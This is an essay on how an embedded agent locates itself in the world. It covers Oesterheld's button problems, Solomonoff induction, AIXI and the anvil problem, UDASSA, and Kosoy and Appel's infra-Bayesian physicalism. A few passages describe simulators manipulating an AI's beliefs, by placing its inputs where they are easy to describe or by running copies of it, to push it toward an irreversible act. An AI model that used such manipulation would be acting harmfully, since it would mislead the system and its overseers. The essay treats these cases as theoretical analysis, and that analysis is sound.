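Suppose the list is 4, 1, 3, 2. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted, so the list becomes 1, 4, 3, 2, then 1, 3, 4, 2, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and then combines them. It also reaches 1, 4, 3, 2 first, but then 1, 4, 2, 3, before combining the halves into 1, 2, 3, 4. Both methods give the same answer for any list of numbers. Oesterheld says they nevertheless have very different "subjective experiences", in quotation marks because nobody supposes that a sorting program feels anything.

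The table compares several processes with a computer that is running merge sort on this list.

| Process | Same program | Same output for every input | Correlated output | Indistinguishable from the inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort on the same list | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Merge sort on an unrelated list | yes | yes | no | no |
| Insertion sort on the same list | no | yes | yes | no, while it is running |
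| A screen showing the first computer's answer | no | no | yes | no |

The second row shows why an instance needs the agent's present observations as well as its program. The last row shows that a process can correlate with a computation without running it. A screen always displays the same result as the computer it is connected to, but the computer does the sorting.

Oesterheld still thinks correlation is a step in the right direction. One could say that a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. Besides the sorting example, he sees a technical problem. Describing the relation between two uncertain quantities generally requires a table of joint probabilities, and no single number from that table gives the probability that the process implements the program. Requiring perfect correlation would avoid this problem if implementation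 is all or nothing, but then insertion sort would count as merge sort, and a twin who agrees with you 99 times in 100 wouldn't count as you.

The right test depends partly on what the agent will use it for. If the agent already knows that another process exists and only wants to predict what it will do, correlation is what matters and the sorting methods are interchangeable. If the agent wants to know which world is actual, it needs to know where its present observations could be occurring. The fourth test is the natural one for this, because an observation can rule out a world only if it differs from what the agent would have observed there.

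### What the agent cannot tell apart

The fourth test is close to a question about minds in general that the essayist Brian Tomasik asks in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* If you were one of two minds built differently, could you tell subjectively which one you were? He uses this question to decide which minds deserve moral concern, and he includes digital minds that run the right algorithms.

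The answer can change over time. The two sorting methods produce different third lists, so a program that could report on its own memory at that step would report something different in each case. But once the sorting is finished, the program may keep only the final list, and then it can't work out which method it used.

A more ambitious argument is that an agent exists in every world it cannot tell apart from its own. It starts with two branches of a quantum universe that are alike except for one extra photon in your room. If the photon never affects what you see, even an ideal reasoner with a complete record of your observations could not tell which branch you were in, so, on this argument, you are in both. Next, suppose the photon does reach your eye and you see a tiny red flash, which you then forget so completely that no trace remains. You were in both branches, then in only one, and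 now you are in both again. The last step concerns facts that you know but are not thinking about. You may have read that the world has 195 countries. In another branch it has 194, and until you search your memory, nothing in your present thoughts differs between the two.

The photon case is fairly easy to accept, but the later ones are harder. In one objection, there are a hundred copies of a prisoner, and one of them learns that he will be shot the next day. He can use a ray to erase his memory of the warning. He could then conclude that he might be any of the hundred and is 99% likely to survive, but he would still be shot the next day. A defender can answer that if the prisoner is all hundred copies, one copy in a hundred dies whether or not he uses the ray, so forgetting gains him nothing. Another objection, which applies directly to the countries example, is that an agent that hasn't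 consulted its memory is just being lazy, and this is poor evidence of where it exists.

The argument also relies on both branches being real. If only one world is actual, the agent can't exist in both, and the argument supports only the more ordinary conclusion that an agent should not rule out a world in which everything would seem the same to her. That still affects the button problems. If the agent in world 1 remembers a detail that agent 2 could not remember, she can exclude world 2 and press. If she forgets the detail, she has to take world 2 seriously again. Forgetting doesn't change her program, so on this test who counts as an instance depends partly on what she currently knows.

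### If there is no fact to find

Oesterheld suspects that no fact settles whether a physical process implements an algorithm, because such a claim seems untestable. Chalmers would disagree, and he has a good answer once someone has specified the automaton and the level of detail. An engineer could change one part of the system and check whether the others respond as the automaton's transition table requires. But no such experiment would tell the agent which automaton *it* is. Oesterheld's suspicion is therefore more convincing about which automaton the agent is than about implementation in general.

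Oesterheld briefly considers a generous rule under which an agent would count anything that could potentially be her as herself. With his payoffs, this has the cautious result that she doesn't press the button, but with other payoffs it could lead her to press. If the button in world 1 destroyed 1 unit and the button in world 2 created 50, she would press under the same rule, and she would lose 1 for certain if agent 2 was somebody else. She would also need some limit on what "could potentially" be her, or rocks and walls would count as her again.

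A commenter on Oesterheld's post pointed out that if there is no objective fact about whether an algorithm exists somewhere, then there is no objective fact about whether an agent exists, and no decision theory can be objectively correct. The commenter allowed that Oesterheld might accept this and regard decision theory as simply something we want to do.

Oesterheld largely accepted it. He agreed that the problem implies some relativism, and replied that decision theories may never have been objectively correct. A probability is correct relative to a prior, a theorem relative to axioms, and an act relative to goals. Justification has to stop somewhere, and these priors, axioms and goals have no further support. Perhaps a decision theory is another such starting point.

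The commenter answered as a realist, saying that a starting point has no justification but can still be right or wrong, depending on how it relates to reality rather than on whether anyone can prove it. The commenter gave three examples. The first is that a statement cannot be both true and false. Nobody can prove this without assuming it, but it may simply be how things are. The second is that if there are three possibilities and no reason to favour any of them, each has a probability of 1/3. The third is that continued existence is an objective goal, because everything that exists tends to go on existing.

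The first example shows that "unprovable" and "neither right nor wrong" are different things, a difference Oesterheld's reply doesn't account for. The second runs into the problem that started the dispute. An agent has to know that there are three possibilities before it can divide its credence equally among them, and in the five-world example it had either two or three, depending on whether the process in *w₃* was an instance of the agent. The third is weak, because a stone also goes on existing and nobody concludes that it has a goal.

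Even realism about starting points would not be enough to give the agent definite advice. Suppose CDT is the objectively correct theory. Its advice in One Button Per Agent depends on whether agent 2 is an instance, so if no fact settles that, it gives no definite advice. Relativism about priors is less of a problem, because an agent with an unjustified prior can still work out what to do. Oesterheld's agent could do the same by treating her choice of bridge as another unjustified starting point. Two agents with the same evidence, goals and decision theory might then disagree about the button without either making a mistake.

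## Solomonoff induction: locating the agent by the shortest program

An agent that treats its bridge as an unjustified starting point still has to pick one or spread its credence over many. Solomonoff induction spreads credence by program length, giving more to shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff designed it to predict sequences of symbols, and it doesn't define a self, but it implies a rule for locating the agent.

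Take a universal machine *U*, a general-purpose computer that can run any program, and let the tosses of a fair coin write its program. A particular program *p* with *ℓ(p)* binary digits, or bits, comes up with probability 2 to the power of minus *ℓ(p)*. The probability of some data *x* is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*, so we add up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the data:

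$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. A 6-bit program prints 01 repeatedly, and a 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/512, so the shorter program counts eight times as much, and the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out.

Some preference for short programs is hard to avoid. There are infinitely many programs, and at most a thousand can each have a probability of 1/1000 or more, so beyond some length every program must have a probability below 1/1000. But this argument permits any ordering among the shorter programs, and halving the weight for each extra bit is a further choice. The main argument for the method is that it predicts well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites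 the central theorem, which limits the total error to an amount proportional to the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's starting probability. With Solomonoff's weights, that logarithm is roughly the length of the shortest program for the true hypothesis. Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will.

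AIXI is the agent that Marcus Hutter built on this. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's acts *a* and give back percepts *e*, each made up of an observation and a reward *r*. At time *t*, AIXI looks ahead to some final time *m* and chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m} r_k\Big)\sum_{p\,:\,p(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to every program that would output those percepts given those acts. The rest is the planning calculation, which averages over the percepts that might follow each act, assumes the best act after each percept, and so on to the end.

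### A universe and a locator

A program could reproduce a robot's camera feed by listing it digit by digit, but the list would be enormous. It could also compute a whole universe from its laws and starting state, then find the camera in that universe and print what the camera records. We can call the second part of such a program the locator. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, writes the two parts as *q*, which generates the universe, and *s*, which extracts one observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen, he selects the one that minimises

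$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to specify one person's location in the universe. About 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun from a list sorted by date of birth. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Locating yourself in a vast universe therefore takes far fewer bits than describing its laws, and Hutter uses this to explain why astronomers were right to accept ever larger universes with humans in no special place.

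The locator is a bridge hypothesis, although nobody wrote it down as one. It specifies which physical thing supplies the agent's data and how to translate that thing's states into digits. Its length counts too, so the method involves the same trade-off between simple physics and a simple bridge that Cai faced. In Hutter's example from planetary astronomy, an Earth-centred theory describes the observations almost directly, so *s* is short. A Sun-centred theory needs a longer *s*, with a change of coordinates to recover what people see from the Earth. It wins only if *q* shrinks by more than *s* grows, or if it predicts the tables more accurately.

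Penalising long locators also gives most of Putnam's rocks very little weight. A mapping that matches a rock's states to an agent's thoughts has to list those thoughts one by one, so it is about as long as the thoughts themselves. Chalmers had no worked-out rule to exclude astronomically large fakes. An agent that uses Solomonoff's weights doesn't need to exclude them outright, because it can give almost no weight to any that are hard to describe.

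It is less certain that the shortest program for somebody's experience has two separate parts. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on these questions, "strongly suspect[ed]" that it does, and simply listing the data is clearly worse. But there may be other ways to compress the experience. For example, a program might reuse the digits that encode the laws of physics as coordinates, which would give a lot of extra weight to whoever lived at that spot.

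### The anvil problem

AIXI's critics object that it cannot represent its own destruction. Suppose a robot running something like AIXI stands under an anvil, next to a lever that drops the anvil. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input, as a video game takes button presses, and nothing in the program can alter how AIXI chooses those actions. AIXI can therefore consider the hypothesis that its observations will go blank if it pulls the lever, but not the hypothesis that it will cease to exist.

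Defenders reply that AIXI would work out that it depends on the computer it runs on. It would find this computer, tamper with it a little and notice that flipping a certain bit changes what it sees next. The best program would then be one that computes a universe and reads AIXI's percepts from that computer. If an anvil crushes the computer, the program has no more percepts to read. The mathematics allows for this because a program may stop printing. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than one, and we can treat the shortfall as the chance that the history ends. An ended history earns no further reward, so if rewards are never negative, AIXI has a reason not to pull the lever that drops the anvil.

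AIXI's prediction depends on what the locator does after the anvil destroys the computer. AIXI has never seen its own percepts stop, so its experience fits equally well with a locator that would then print nothing, one that would print zeros forever, and one that would switch to the nearest working camera. Watching anvils fall on other computers doesn't help much, because it improves the part of the program that describes the universe, which is the same for all these locators. AIXI can compare them only by their length.

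The defence also covers only AIXI's observations. AIXI might learn where those come from, but it can't learn how its decisions are produced. If the anvil damages the processor without destroying it, the robot might choose at random from then on. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every later step, so AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing the best act after the blow. The closest it can get to the truth is a program in which its acts stop having any effect. It can't find a program that describes its own damaged decision-making because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

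### Agents that predict their own acts

An obvious repair is to make one program account for the agent's acts as well as its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its whole history of alternating acts and percepts as a single sequence drawn from Solomonoff's distribution. When it considers an act, it gives more weight to programs that would have predicted that act, so its acts are evidence about the world, as they are under EDT.

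Joint AIXI is still uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses generates its acts. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the acts. The environment repeats the agent's last digit, a rule that a simple learner with four hypotheses could identify in a few steps. They prove that for some infinite sequence of acts, joint AIXI's predictor never settles into near-certainty that the next percept will match the act, and the probability it gives to all the percepts so far falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI's predictor, that probability stays above a fixed positive number whatever the acts are.

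Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would behave badly when it chooses its own actions, because the damaging sequence is uncomputable and joint AIXI might never choose it. They also show that if we rescale the probabilities to add up to one at every step, the predictor learns any deterministic environment on its list, even when an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

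A more thorough repair puts the agent on its own list of hypotheses. Researchers at MIRI did this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of machines that can consult the same device. Every hypothesis is a machine with access to the oracle, so a version of AIXI that uses the oracle is one of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated. They think its main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

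Meulemans and colleagues build a general theory of such agents. They call the agent and its environment together a "universe", which gives probabilities for both the agent's next act and its next percept. The agent starts with a prior over universes and updates it on its acts and percepts. If the prior gives the true universe a positive probability, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. This condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on its list of hypotheses. Adding that behaviour to the list can change the behaviour, which makes the list incomplete again. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs on its own list can also use, and they prove that one exists.

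The theory also gives a reason to expect similar agents. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes 2,000, while describing two identical ones takes 1,000 plus a short instruction to use the description twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Their agents use EDT, partly because it can lead twins to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent would also not press the button in One Button Per Agent.

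However, a universe in this theory is a probability distribution over the acts and percepts of one designated agent. The agent never has to search a grid of cells for the process that is itself, because the theory assumes it has already been located. The damaged processor also remains a problem, because the theory's ideal planner replaces predictions of its later acts with the best available acts. It would even take those good acts as evidence that the blow had done no harm. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant, handles this better because it plans one step ahead and uses learned predictions of what it will do afterwards, but it keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment.

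### UDASSA

UDASSA makes the locator the whole answer to the question of who you are. Finney (2005) set it out in *UD + ASSA*, on a mailing list about the idea that every possible universe exists. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the cryptographer Wei Dai had proposed it there first and later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory. "UD" stands for the universal distribution, which is Solomonoff's weighting. "ASSA" is the absolute self-selection assumption, which is that you should reason as if your present experience were a random draw from all observer-moments. An observer-moment is a stretch of somebody's experience too short to contain any noticeable change.

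Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* gives every pattern of information a "measure", roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The draw of observer-moments is weighted by this measure, so you should expect to be one with a high measure.

Suppose a universe takes 1,000 bits to compute and contains two copies of you with exactly the same thoughts and observations. Copy A takes another 100 bits to locate and copy B takes 110. If we ignore all longer programs, the weights are

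$$A:\ 2^{-1100} \qquad\qquad B:\ 2^{-1110}$$

The universe part is the same for both, so it cancels out and leaves a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. You should be about 99.9% confident that you are A.

If A is agent 1 and B is agent 2 in One Button Per Agent, a CDT agent has a probability of 1/1025 of being agent 2. Her expected value from pressing is 1 − 51/1025, or about 0.95, compared with −24.5 if she were equally likely to be either agent. A six-bit gap in program length is enough to make her press, but a five-bit gap isn't. The gap makes no difference to an EDT agent whose partner always acts as she does.

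In One Button Per World, the gap changes the recommended action under both CDT and EDT. If the two worlds' laws have equally long descriptions but agent 2 takes ten more bits to locate, world 2 gets a probability of 1/1025, and pressing is worth about 0.95 under both theories.

Being an instance has now become a matter of degree. In the five-world example, a locator can read the borderline process in *w₃* as an observer of *o* if it includes a translation from that process's format into the agent's. If the translation takes *b* extra bits, *w₃* keeps 2 to the power of minus *b* of the weight it would have had as a full instance. With *w₄* worth 10 and *w₃* worth −6, the value of *a₁* is

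$$\frac{10 - 6\cdot 2^{-b}}{1 + 2^{-b}}$$

When *b* is zero, the value of *a₁* is 2, as before, so the agent prefers *a₂*, which gives her 4. If translation takes a single bit, the value of *a₁* rises to about 4.7 and she switches to *a₁*. She no longer needs a yes-or-no answer about the process in *w₃*, but her choice now depends on very small differences in program length.

### What the weights depend on

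Program length depends on the programming language, and so on the choice of universal machine. The usual reply, which Finney gives too, is that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so the weights on two machines differ by at most a constant factor. In ordinary prediction, enough data will outweigh any constant. But A and B have the same data, so the choice of machine alone can determine which copy gets more weight, and on some other machine B would be ten bits easier to find. A defender can insist on simple, natural machines and hope that they give roughly the same weights, but nobody has a precise account of which machines are natural, and a difference of only ten bits between machines is enough to reverse the odds.

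The machine also limits which worlds the agent can believe in. Dai asked about a device that could tell whether any given program would ever halt. No computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives such devices a probability of zero. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, conceded that this is a reason not to adopt the distribution unless we are certain that no such device could exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that people would build the distribution into an AI, which could then never accept that anything uncomputable existed, whatever it saw. He still thought the idea could serve as a stepping stone to something more general. Reflective oracles widen the range of worlds an agent can consider, but only to those that a machine with access to such an oracle can compute.

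Many people find it stranger that UDASSA favours places that are easy to describe. Imagine a million copies of you in identical rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, where the simplest locator uses the room number. In binary, 1,000,000 has nineteen more digits than 1, so the copy in room 1 gets about half a million times the weight of the copy in the last room, even before counting the extra digits needed to mark where a number ends. Standing beside an unusually large sign could also raise a copy's weight. Yet all the copies are equally real, and the one in the last room will be confidently wrong about where she is. In the button example, a gap of ten bits makes two CDT agents each 99.9% sure of being agent 1, so both press, for a total of −49.

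Defenders answer that an agent with infinitely many copies must favour some of them, because probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many rooms. Weights that shrink as the room numbers grow can still add up to one. Unequal weights may also help with brains that form by chance in empty space, complete with false memories. In a universe that lasts long enough, these could vastly outnumber ordinary people, but each one would need a long program to locate it and so would get little weight. This is a good argument for unequal weights in an infinite world, but a much weaker one for unequal weights between two copies in neighbouring rooms, which Solomonoff's method also gives. People in some universe who understood the rule could also manipulate an agent by running copies of it in an easily described place. The agent would then have to conclude that it was probably one of those copies.

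Hardware matters for a similar reason. A locator that works by position needs fewer bits to find a larger object. If one computer's wires have 1,024 times the cross-section of another's, a locator can pick out a point inside them with ten fewer bits, so a mind on the thicker machine gets 1,024 times the weight. Finney's view that "copies count", even exact ones, supports this extra weight, though it looks like a mistake because thicker wires make no difference to the mind's thoughts. If we sliced the thick computer lengthwise into 1,024 thin ones that all ran the same program, on his view they would together have 1,024 times the weight of one. If the thick computer had counted only once, the total weight would jump when we cut the last strand of metal connecting them.

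That reply depends on an assumption about how locators work. A locator might search for "the machine running this program" and ignore its size, in which case thickness would make no difference. Nobody knows which kind of locator is shorter on a given universal machine. The same uncertainty applies to the numbered rooms and the large sign. Most confident claims about what UDASSA implies in particular cases, including its critics' examples, are therefore guesses about programs that nobody has written.

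The remaining worry is that a universe could be so large that all the information describing ours is in the locator *s*. A very short program *q* can write out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one long string, and that string contains a complete record of our universe somewhere. Hutter points out that this gains nothing. The locator has to specify the record digit by digit, so the bits saved in *q* are added to *s*. He gives a similar answer about a program that runs every possible program, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. To find our universe in the output, the locator must contain the program for our universe, so the total is slightly longer than that program on its own.

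However, the program that runs everything is only slightly longer, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight, and no observation can count against it. It makes the same predictions as the ordinary theory but differs about what exists. Oesterheld meant only one of the two worlds in One Button Per World to exist, but in Finney's picture all patterns of information exist, including agent 2 and her button. Agent 2 is hard to locate, which makes it unlikely that you are her, but her actions can still harm people in her world. If both worlds have the same measure and the agents always act alike, an EDT agent who accepts Finney's picture values pressing at −24.5 and doesn't press. With the same ten-bit gap, an EDT agent who thinks that only one of the worlds is actual expects to gain 0.95 and presses.

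## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: which computations a universe runs

Under Solomonoff's method, each hypothesis includes a locator that picks out the agent's data, and the locator's length affects what the agent believes. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalised induction that has no locators. Each of its hypotheses describes a world without mentioning the agent, and the agent then separately calculates whether that world runs its program.

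Kosoy gave one of her reasons in a podcast interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. If the AI's hypotheses predict pixels, one of them can say that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. This hypothesis is barely longer than ordinary physics, because "all the pixels are black" takes very few bits to state. But a camera under a towel is very complicated to describe in terms of particles or fields, so a law of nature that singled it out would be enormously long.

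She also worried that people in a universe with simple laws could deliberately deceive the AI by simulating it and writing its inputs somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of some electrons. If the hypothesis that its inputs came from there were 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI would think it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The simulators could then feed the AI one false prediction that led it to do something irreversible. Kosoy and Appel don't claim to prevent such attacks, but they expect the false hypothesis to lose most of its advantage once the true one no longer needs a long locator.

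### Sets of probability distributions

"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the agent represents uncertainty. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so the truth may not be on its list of hypotheses. Suppose it receives a 0 or a 1 each day. The digits on even days follow a pattern that is on its list, but it knows nothing about the odd days and treats them as tosses of a fair coin. If only a third of the odd-day digits are 1s, every complete hypothesis on the list is false. Kosoy points out that an ordinary Bayesian learner may then fail to learn the even-day pattern.

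An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. It can specify the pattern on the even days and allow anything on the odd ones. The agent has no view on which distribution in the set is more likely, a state Kosoy calls Knightian uncertainty. For each act, the agent works out the worst expected result under any distribution in the set, then picks the act whose worst expected result is best.

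For example, suppose the agent knows only that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. It can bet one unit at even odds on heads or tails, or not bet. The worst case for a bet on heads is a probability of 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 0.4. The worst case for a bet on tails is 0.6, which gives an expected loss of 0.2. So the agent doesn't bet. An agent that averaged the range to 0.45 would bet on tails and expect to gain 0.1, but it would have no guarantee if the average was wrong. The cautious agent's expected result is at least as good as its worst case, provided that the true probability is in its range.

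Kosoy and Appel developed this approach before applying it to naturalised induction. One reason they developed it was Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor simulates the agent. The agent can't simulate the predictor, so it can't have a complete model of the predictor on its list.

### Programs and physical states in one hypothesis

Each hypothesis in the theory combines beliefs about two things. The first is what programs output. *Γ* is the set of "computational universes", and each member *y* of *Γ* assigns an output to every program the agent is considering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which is 63 in one member of *Γ* and 42 in another. An agent that hasn't worked out the product has to allow for both. Each *y* also assigns outputs to programs that never finish, which does no harm because nothing the agent sees could contradict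 those outputs.

The second is the physical world. *Φ* is the set of its possible states or histories. Different hypotheses can use different sets. For example, one might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis *Θ* is a set of joint beliefs about the pair (*y*, *x*), where *x* is a member of *Φ*. Someone who starts a program may not know what it will output or what number will appear on the screen, but she knows that the two will match. *Θ* has to include such connections because the theory uses them to determine which programs are running.

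Each belief in *Θ* is a "contribution", which gives every pair a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to at most 1. An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution whose weights sum to exactly 1. *Θ* must also contain every mixture and every limit of its members, and every contribution formed by lowering some of a member's weights.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes *Θ* and adds a third item to each pair, *α*, which is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts. If every *y* in *α* gives a program the same output, that output is physically manifest, and the universe runs the program. If *α* contains one *y* with 7 × 9 = 63 and another with 7 × 9 = 42, nothing in the physical universe depends on which is right. Ogren notes that this can be true only if nobody has ever typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in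 their head or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

Write Br(*Θ*) for the result of the transform. A contribution *θ*, which gives weights to triples (*y*, *α*, *x*), belongs to Br(*Θ*) if it meets two conditions:

1. *θ*(*y*, *α*, *x*) is zero unless *y* is in *α*, because the physical facts can't rule out the true outputs.
2. For every function *s* that replaces each computational universe *y* with some computational universe *s*(*y*), the contribution *θₛ* belongs to *Θ*, where

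$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\,\ni\,y'}\ \sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

The inner sum collects the weight of every *y* that *s* turns into *y′*. The outer sum includes only those sets *α* that contain *y′*, so we drop any case where the replacement falls outside *α*. In other words, we may change the outputs of programs however we like within what the physical facts leave open, and the original hypothesis must still allow the result.

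In the smallest example, one program outputs 0 or 1 and the physical world is a single lamp, so *Γ* is {0, 1} and *Φ* is {dark, lit}. The set *α* can be {0} or {1}, which means the program is running, or {0, 1}, which means it isn't. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

In the first case, the lamp shows the output, so the hypothesis allows only (0, dark) and (1, lit). A contribution with all its weight on (1, {0, 1}, lit) would describe a universe where the program isn't running. Since 0 is also in *α*, condition 2 lets us change the 1 to a 0, which gives (0, lit). The hypothesis doesn't allow that, so this contribution is not in Br(*Θ*). If all the weight is on (1, {1}, lit) instead, changing the 1 to a 0 takes us outside *α*, so we drop the case and nothing is left to violate the hypothesis. The transform therefore returns only (0, {0}, dark) and (1, {1}, lit),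 along with their mixtures and lower-weight versions, so the program is certainly running.

Next, suppose the lamp stays dark whatever the output is. Changing the output in (1, {0, 1}, dark) gives (0, dark), which the hypothesis allows, so the program may not be running. But (1, {1}, dark) also passes, for the same reason as before. The transform returns both possibilities and assigns no probability to either.

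The lamp might also depend only partly on the output. Say it is lit with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.7 if the output is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on "dark" and 0.2 on "lit", for a total of 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running. We can think of the lamp as showing the output half the time and otherwise lighting at random, with probability 0.4.

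| The lamp | Chance it is lit if the output is 0 | Chance it is lit if the output is 1 | Probability that the program is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ignores the output | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| partly depends on the output | 0.2 | 0.7 | at least 0.5 |

Chalmers also used a counterfactual test, but he asked what a system would do if its physical state were different, whereas Kosoy and Appel ask how the physical world would differ if the program's output were different. Their test excludes Putnam's rock, at least as a definite case of running the agent, because the rock's states would be the same whatever the program went on to output.

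### Why ordinary probabilities will not do

A commenter asked Kosoy whether the theory could work with ordinary probabilities. She replied that it couldn't, because the transform would then imply that more or less every program is always running.

The lamp that ignores the output shows why. If we replace complete uncertainty with even odds, (0, dark) and (1, dark) each have a probability of 1/2. If the program isn't running, *α* is always {0, 1}, so we can change every 1 to a 0. That puts a weight of 1 on (0, dark), but the hypothesis allows only 1/2. If *α* is {0} when the output is 0 and {1} when it is 1, changing every 1 to a 0 moves half the cases outside *α*. We drop those cases, which leaves 1/2 on (0, dark), as the hypothesis requires. So the program is running in any result whose weights add up to 1, even though the lamp doesn't depend on its output.

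Kosoy concludes that asking whether a universe runs a program makes sense only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. For 2 + 2, whose output the agent already knows, the answer is always yes. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour, or it can't meaningfully compare the acts it might choose.

This makes "running" depend on what the agent already knows, which seems to support Oesterheld's suspicion that no fact settles whether a process implements an algorithm. Kosoy and Appel's partial answer is that the agent is part of the universe, so once it learns a fact, that fact is manifest in its memory, and anyone else who understands the agent should agree. They hope to turn this into a theorem. However, the answer doesn't cover possible worlds that lack the agent. Under the transform, every fact the agent is sure of still counts as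 manifest in those worlds, even though the agent's memory isn't there to make it so.

### How the agent finds itself

Chalmers left open which automaton an agent should look for, and Kosoy and Appel answer that it should look for its own source code. The agent's program, *G*, takes a history *h* of past acts and observations and returns the next act. Programmers can write a program that has access to its own text, so the agent can know *G*. AIXI can't do this because it is uncomputable and has no finite source code. People don't know their own source code, but Kosoy doesn't think this stops them from using the theory as advice. They can follow a procedure that does have access to its own text.

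Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case in which *G* would raise the left hand on seeing a red room with the case in which *G* would raise the right. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, it is running *G* with "red room" as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the physical universe is the same in both, the hypothesis doesn't predict that the agent will see one.

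In this theory, the agent can test a hypothesis without translating physics into sensory input. It also doesn't take its own existence for granted, so a hypothesis that explains why the universe runs *G* has an advantage over one that doesn't. Kosoy mentions evolution as one such explanation.

The definition depends on outputs, not on how a process produces them. If the agent knows that two programs always give the same output, the universe runs both or neither, so insertion sort and merge sort count as one program. A screen that shows a computer's answer makes the answer as manifest as the computer does. Of the four tests for being an instance, the definition is closest to the two that compare outputs. It does not require the process to feel the same from the inside.

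The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy imagines two servers in different rooms running the same AI, then the same servers side by side, then one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one, and concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies. The universe either runs *G* on a given history or doesn't, though a hypothesis may assign a probability to its doing so. A computer with thicker wires therefore gets no extra weight, whereas Finney's view could give it a thousand times the weight.

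A universe can still run *G* on two different histories, such as one with a red room and one with a green room. The agent then expects both histories to happen. A hypothesis on which the universe runs *G* on almost every history has little effect on the agent's choices, because almost every history happens whatever the agent does.

### How it chooses

The agent wants to minimise a loss *L*(*y*, *α*), which depends on which programs run and what they output. The loss can't be a function of the physical state *x*, because different hypotheses describe physics in different terms, and the agent would again need a bridge from quarks or fields to the things it cares about. An agent that wants paperclips has to want the universe to run computations that simulate a world with paperclips in it. As Kosoy told Filan, this means the agent sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it.

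The agent considers each policy *π*. It keeps only the contributions in which *G*'s outputs match *π*, finds the highest expected loss among them, and chooses the policy for which that figure is lowest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\substack{\theta\,\in\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\\ \theta\ \text{matches}\ \pi}}\ \sum_{y,\alpha,x}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

If the agent has several hypotheses, it does this calculation for each one and averages the results, weighted by ordinary prior probabilities. The rule is updateless because the agent chooses its whole policy in advance, and it applies to problems like counterfactual mugging, in which the agent acts after a coin has landed. Ogren describes the result as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory.

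Kosoy and Appel add the restriction that a history counts only if the universe has also run *G* on each earlier part of it, and only if the acts in it are the ones *G* chose. The agent treats what *G* does on any other history as outside its control. Otherwise, if someone ran *G* on a history that never took place, such as a memory of a room the agent never entered, the agent would have to treat that copy's acts as its own choices. It could then never trust its memory, and so could never learn. A history that includes sleep or an anaesthetic can still count, because the first observation after waking directly follows the last one before it.

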